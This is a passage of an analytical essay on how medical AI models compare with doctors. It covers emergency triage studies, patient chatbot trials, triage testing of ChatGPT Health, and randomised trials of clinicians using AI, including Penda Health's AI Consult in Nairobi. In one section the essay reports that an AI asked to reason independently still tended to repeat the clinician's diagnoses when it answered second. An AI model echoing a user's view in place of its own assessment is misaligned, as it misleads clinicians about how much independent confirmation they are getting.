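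The correction followed Kristen Panthagani's critique *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), published the day after the study. Panthagani, a doctor near the end of her emergency medicine training, calls the result impressive for an AI model but says it can't show that AI beats emergency doctors, because the study didn't test any. She compares it to an LLM beating a dermatologist at a neurosurgery exam. She also points out that the internists did worse than o1 at the two stages emergency doctors normally handle, but matched it at admission, the stage internists handle.

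The comparison with a dermatologist is too harsh, because all 76 patients went on to a general medical ward or intensive care, and were therefore the kind of patients internists diagnose a few hours later. The internists may also have caught up with the AI at admission simply because they could by then read other doctors' conclusions. Still, emergency doctors write differentials from nurses' notes every day and internists don't, and the experiment can't show how much that practice helps.

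Panthagani also objects to the task. When she first sees a patient, she mainly wants to find out whether they have something that could kill them, so emergency doctors deliberately favour dangerous conditions in their lists. If she could name only five causes of chest pain, she would include a heart attack before heartburn, even though heartburn is more common. Such a list can be right even though it will often leave out the final diagnosis. She would rather know how often the AI misses a deadly condition.

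This is the stronger of her two objections, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. If emergency doctors use their five diagnoses to list dangerous possibilities, they might have scored lower than the internists on a scale based only on the final diagnosis. Testing them could have widened o1's lead without showing that o1 was safer. The effect might be modest in this sample because all the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so a dangerous condition was more likely to be the correct diagnosis than it would be among patients in the waiting room.

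The experiment is limited even as a comparison with internists, because it included only two. Seventy-six patients are enough to measure two doctors fairly well, but not to show how doctors in general would do. After the emergency physician's assessment, the two internists were 9 points apart, and o1 was 11 points ahead of the better one. At admission they were still 9 points apart, but o1's lead was down to 3. Because the two colleagues differed that much, a third might have matched the model. The internists' task was also tedious. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report that each internist wrote 237 separate lists, for patients they would never meet and whose care didn't depend on the answer.

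*ChatGPT With GPT-4 Outperforms Emergency Department Physicians in Diagnostic Accuracy*, a retrospective pilot study, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the emergency department resident who had treated each patient, using the discharge diagnosis several days later as the right answer. GPT-3.5 did as well as the residents and GPT-4 did better, so emergency experience doesn't automatically remove a model's advantage. But the residents were still in training, and the study didn't test triage because the models had laboratory results. The doctors who did worse than GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 154 emergency cases were apparently junior too. Neither study shows how an experienced emergency attending would do with only a triage note.

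Brodeur's team may already have some of the data needed to compare the AI with the treating doctors. The Beth Israel Deaconess records contain the emergency physicians' reasoning about the same 76 patients, and graders could check how often it included the final diagnosis. The comparison would be rough because the notes weren't written as ranked lists, but it would involve the right doctors, the ones who had seen the patients.

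### What the authors have said in reply

The authors do not appear to have directly answered the complaint about specialty, but they had already conceded much of the complaint about the task in their paper.

The closest thing to a reply is an interview Adam Rodman gave to Narang in June, after the coverage had died down. He said the study's basic claim was that the models' performance is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes" and holds up on real clinical data. He compared the AI's role to "a second set of eyes" and said deploying it would not necessarily improve care.

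Two internists are a reasonable baseline for that claim. They missed the diagnosis in nearly half of the patients at triage, so o1's 67% was not the result of easy cases. But comparing o1 with them is not a good way to decide whether to use it in triage, one of the two uses Rodman has in mind, according to Harvard Magazine. A hospital would need the figure Panthagani asks for to make that decision. The study's closest measure is its count of cannot-miss diagnoses in the Healer cases.

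### Microsoft's generalists

Microsoft's doctors had a harder time than either internist. The 21 generalists averaged 20% on the journal's cases, against about 80% for MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues call this baseline a "first-order approximation" and explain that it is low because the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or the guidelines built into many hospital record systems.

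The ban on searching kept doctors from finding the answers, but it also put them at a disadvantage. In the version published in October, doctors who could look things up scored 14 points higher than those who could not. That difference is less than a quarter of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI. Nobody has measured how much calling a specialist would raise doctors' scores.

The working conditions probably lowered the doctors' scores too. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could and never told them whether a diagnosis was right. The average doctor did 36 cases at about 12 minutes each, which adds up to about seven hours of typing questions to a chatbot about unusual cases from the journal. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to get more cases right. This could mean the better doctors were more thorough, or that others gave up on cases they might have solved.

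The 20% is a poor guide to ordinary practice, mainly because of the cases chosen. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, three physicians diagnosed 45 vignettes that ranged from complaints people can treat at home to emergencies. They got 41 (91%) right and GPT-4 got 44, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the doctors misdiagnosed minor complaints, they tended to suspect something too serious, such as a blocked and folded bowel when the patient had constipation. That kind of mistake can't show up in a benchmark made up entirely of serious illnesses.

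Together, the two results show how little beating doctors on rare cases might change in a clinic. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a family doctor's patients are as puzzling as the journal's, and that the doctor correctly diagnoses 20% of those and 91% of everyone else. The doctor's overall accuracy is 89.6%. An AI that correctly diagnoses 80% of the puzzling patients and matches the doctor on the rest would reach 90.8%. Those 1.2 points could mean a great deal to the patients concerned, but the AI's overall advantage would disappear if it were just over a point less accurate than the doctor on ordinary complaints.

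Even when a study compares AI with the patients' own doctors, choosing cases those doctors found hard can distort the result. *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* looked at six older patients whose diagnosis had been delayed. The clinicians' differentials included the right diagnosis for three of them, and GPT-4's included it for five. But the study included only patients whose doctors had struggled, so the doctors were bound to look bad. A fair test would also include patients whom the doctors diagnosed promptly, because GPT-4 might have got some of them wrong.

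Generalists are still a reasonable comparison for some purposes. Nori and colleagues suggest that the system could help most in remote or poorly equipped places, where the alternative to an AI may be one generalist with no colleagues to consult. In a city with a teaching hospital, the alternative is referral to a specialist, and Microsoft's study did not compare the AI with specialists.

### How would doctors score under the MGB rule?

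The best clue comes from the Healer cases, where attendings and residents wrote out and justified a differential diagnosis at each of four stages, much as the models in the MGB study had to. In the original 2024 comparison, the median score for reasoning was 10 out of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attendings and 8 for residents. Doctors and GPT-4 were about level on diagnostic accuracy, measured by how high the right condition came on the list.

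Those medians make the doctors look excellent. The Science study instead reports how many answers got full marks, and the same doctors look dreadful:

| | Median score | Answers without full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Attendings | 9 out of 10 | 65% |
| Residents | 8 out of 10 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 10 out of 10 | 41% |

An all-or-nothing rule would therefore fail experienced doctors about two times in three, even though their work typically earned nine marks out of ten. So a failure rate of 65% under such a rule can describe competent doctors, although this scale differs from the MGB test because it rewards a good write-up and doesn't require a complete list.

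The cannot-miss diagnoses are closer to the MGB rule, since they come from a fixed list of conditions that a differential ought to include. o1-preview left out at least one in at least half of the cases, and Brodeur and colleagues found that it did not differ significantly from the attendings or residents. If the doctors had named every dangerous condition in every case, the model would very probably have scored significantly worse than they did. So the doctors' lists were almost certainly incomplete too, although the published result doesn't show how often.

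Doctors also disagree with one another, which limits how well they could match a single answer key. The two emergency physicians who separately rated findings for *ER-Reason* chose the same rating 53% of the time. In the probability survey, clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview. Both results make it unlikely that two doctors would reliably list the same six conditions, though neither measures this. If disagreements were independent, a doctor who agreed with the key on 90% of choices would still fail nearly half of the questions with six choices.

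Rao's group could find out how doctors compare by giving the 29 cases to a few dozen of them, with web search off and the same students grading the answers. If the doctors failed 20% of the differential diagnosis questions, the models' 80% failure rate would be a serious shortfall. If the doctors failed 70%, most of the weakness that headlines attributed to AI would be shared by anyone who has to guess what is on the answer key.

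## Whether test results predict results in real use

Even a fair comparison with doctors would leave out the person using the AI. In the MGB study and in the Science study's emergency experiment, researchers gave a model a case and scored its answer. In practice, somebody has to decide what to tell the model, read the reply and act on it, and a mistake at any of these steps can keep a capable model from helping.

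Both teams agree that AI should not diagnose patients unsupervised. Neither team watched patients or doctors use the models it tested, so the evidence on real use comes from other studies.

### Patients on their own

The most direct test is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised study from February 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten scenarios to answer as if the symptoms were their own. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, which could be meningitis or bleeding around the brain.

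Participants chose an action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of those conditions counted as correct, which is far more lenient than the MGB rule.

Three groups could each consult a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

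When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it succeeded a little under half the time.

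| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Scores fell by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by at least another 34 between the second and the third. Of the models, Command R+ did worst when it had the whole scenario and best in conversation, although the margins of error in the second row overlap.

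The first loss came largely from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

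The second loss is more surprising because the right answer was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, and 39% of those were correct, so they did barely better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. The MGB rule rewards a complete list, which a doctor can narrow down with tests, but a patient at home doesn't have those tests and mostly has to guess.

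Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be careful with any test in which software plays the patient, including Microsoft's benchmark.

The study's participants weren't ill or frightened, and they were paid £2.25 each, so some may have stopped at the first plausible condition. But the control group had the same incentives and did better. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but it is less clear that they would help people choose among the conditions they suggest.

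### Triage advice from newer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. A Mount Sinai team tested it within weeks. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, had argued that chatbots struggle when information is scarce. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, such as a friend playing down the symptoms or the patient having no insurance.

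ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in more than half of the emergencies. It also recommended too much urgency in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. ChatGPT Health's suicide warnings appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in those where users described a specific plan to harm themselves.

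The emergency figure is weaker than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on only four of the 60 scenarios, each run 16 times. Two are about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses, made up of 28 of the 32 about asthma and five of the 32 about ketoacidosis. The strokes and severe allergic reactions that Mount Sinai's researchers say it handled well apparently don't count towards the figure.

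Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same four scenarios to six other models. With the original wording, which required the model to choose one of four letters, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models got the same patient-style messages but had to choose a letter, it was 21%.

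In every free-text "failure", the scorers had classed the advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day and go to an emergency department if the readings were high. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe. The test ended before the patient could reply with a glucose reading, which would have made the advice definite.

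These results show that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would send someone with a real emergency home. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers tested other models through a programming interface and not the product itself. The suicide warnings are a separate problem that this criticism doesn't address.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots differ a lot and can either overstate or understate how urgent a case is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies but judged only 42% of the 112 cases correctly. Most of its errors overstated the urgency, which is safer for the patient but would fill emergency departments with people who don't need them.

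*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November study, tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 was not urgent enough in four of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11.

No member of the public used the AI in any of these newer tests, so they correspond to the first row of the Oxford table, where the models also did well. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still "have the upper hand".

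### Doctors with an AI to consult

The first well-known trial of doctors using a chatbot found almost no benefit, even though doctors should be better than patients at describing a case and judging the reply. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Science study reused these scores for its unpublished cases.

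The results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and nine of the 25 doctors given access to it had used it at most once before the trial. The researchers had also refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors had to work out what to type. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write better prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software, might close some of the gap.

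A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), supplied the doctors' scores for the Science study's management cases. GPT-4 did help this time, and *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that doctors with access to it made safer decisions but spent longer on each case.

By 2026, researchers were testing different ways for doctors to work with an AI, as well as whether access to one helped. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a customised GPT-4 that offered its opinion either before or after theirs and then combined the two. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with traditional resources. The gain was much larger than in 2024, which suggests that how doctors use a model matters as much as having it. *AI Consilium*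 (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that the teams again weren't clearly better than the AI by itself.

The order also matters because the AI tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses when it went second, even though its instructions were to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases reported in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first.

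Suppose the doctor treating the man with chest pain types that she suspects a heart attack and asks whether the AI agrees. If it does, she has learned less than she thinks, since it might be agreeing mainly because she suggested the diagnosis. She would do better to enter the findings first and not mention her suspicion until she has seen the AI's list of possible diagnoses.

Doctors can also make mistakes by following an AI's advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI help raised doctors' accuracy overall, but some abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't fully solve the problem.

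The most recent trial used real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; since updated with newer models) tested 101 generalist doctors on six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

The doctors scored modestly better with AI help, but still worse than leading models alone. They averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI per case. Like the Oxford participants, they failed to use much of the information it gave them, and they often left out its good recommendations. Adding those recommendations to the doctors' answers would have produced better plans than either the doctors' or the AI's, so the doctors knew things that the AI had missed.

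Wu and colleagues also measured how often following a model's advice directly could cause severe harm. The rate ranged from 2.9% of cases for the safest model to 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model failed to recommend something important. This supports Rao's group's concern with what models leave out, though most of these omissions were missing actions, not missing diagnoses. The results also show that harmful omissions are far less common in the best models than an 80% failure rate might suggest.

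### AI in working clinics

The best evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician types and comment on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

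*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had an AI tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved AI reviewed a random sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the error rate fell from about 35% of visits to about 29%.

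That would be a large improvement, but the reviewers saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. Among patients, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a small difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, reports a trial that measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days.

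Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with AI. Neither this nor the raw difference was statistically significant. The plausible range for the adjusted effect of AI runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

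The records were better in the AI group, where the odds that expert reviewers judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this improvement in its headline and the lack of a clear effect on patients in its first sentence. It was published by NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that some of the trial's authors belong to.

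These results are compatible. If a third of visits include a diagnostic error but treatment fails for only 2% of patients, at most about 6% of the errors can lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Preventing one error in every 18 visits would therefore prevent roughly three failures per 1,000 patients, unless the tool was especially good at catching dangerous errors. The trial was too small to detect that difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

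Rare errors can still matter a great deal to one family. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest after the tool prompted her to check. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinician said the child would otherwise have gone home.

The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The 27 hospital admissions and six deaths were spread about evenly between the groups, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI, but the numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who followed every alert would sometimes make things worse.

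Clinicians followed the tool's advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. In the earlier study, clinicians had also ignored many alerts until Penda's managers started coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The trial added no such measures, which may be one reason its effects were modest. A hospital that bought the tool and did nothing else would probably get results closer to the trial's than to the earlier study's.

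The findings may not carry over to a Boston hospital, where doctors have more training and more tests available. The tool might also do more in rural clinics than the findings suggest, since Penda already audits its clinicians' work and coaches them.

### Which earlier test resembles each use

GPT-4o was one of the weakest models on the MGB study's vignettes, yet it seems to have reduced clinicians' errors in Nairobi. It scored 95% on the Oxford study's scenarios but didn't help the members of the public who used it. Its test scores therefore didn't predict whether it would help people in practice. That depends largely on who supplies the information and what they can do with the answer.

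The MGB study tested the chatbots that patients use, but gave them a history and examination that a doctor had written up. AMIE's study in Boston is closer to a patient using a chatbot alone, because real patients described their own symptoms. AMIE also asked them questions, so a system designed for the purpose may be able to prevent some of the first loss in the Oxford table. But the 90% is a score for AMIE's list of conditions. It doesn't measure which condition the patients would have picked from that list, the step where the larger loss in the Oxford table occurred.

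The Boston clinic had screened out emergencies, so none of the earlier tests is a good guide to what would happen if the man with chest pain consulted a chatbot at home. Mount Sinai's researchers advise people with chest pain to seek medical care directly, which is clearly right for a man with a torn aorta.

**A doctor who wants a second opinion.** The Science study's emergency experiment is the closest test of this use, particularly at triage, before the record contains another doctor's assessment. The AI was given text that a doctor would paste into a chatbot, and its five possible diagnoses take seconds to read. The doctor would mainly want to know how often the AI names a correct diagnosis that she has missed. At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better internist, so it must have named a correct diagnosis that the internist missed for at least nine of the 76 patients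 (12%). Trials of doctors using AI suggest that the internist often wouldn't have accepted the suggestion.

**A supervised system in a clinic.** AMIE's Boston study is close to real use for software that interviews patients before they see a doctor, although it had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out. For software that checks records in the background, the emergency experiment again has the most realistic text. But all of its patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, whereas the records AI Consult checks are mostly about coughs, fevers and stomach complaints. A clinic therefore can't use o1's 67% to predict how many alerts it would get or how many would be worth acting on.

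Microsoft's benchmark is further from all three uses because its cases involve rare diseases and its Gatekeeper answers every question clearly. It may be more relevant to a specialist team stuck on a difficult case, with time to order tests and someone to check the reasoning.
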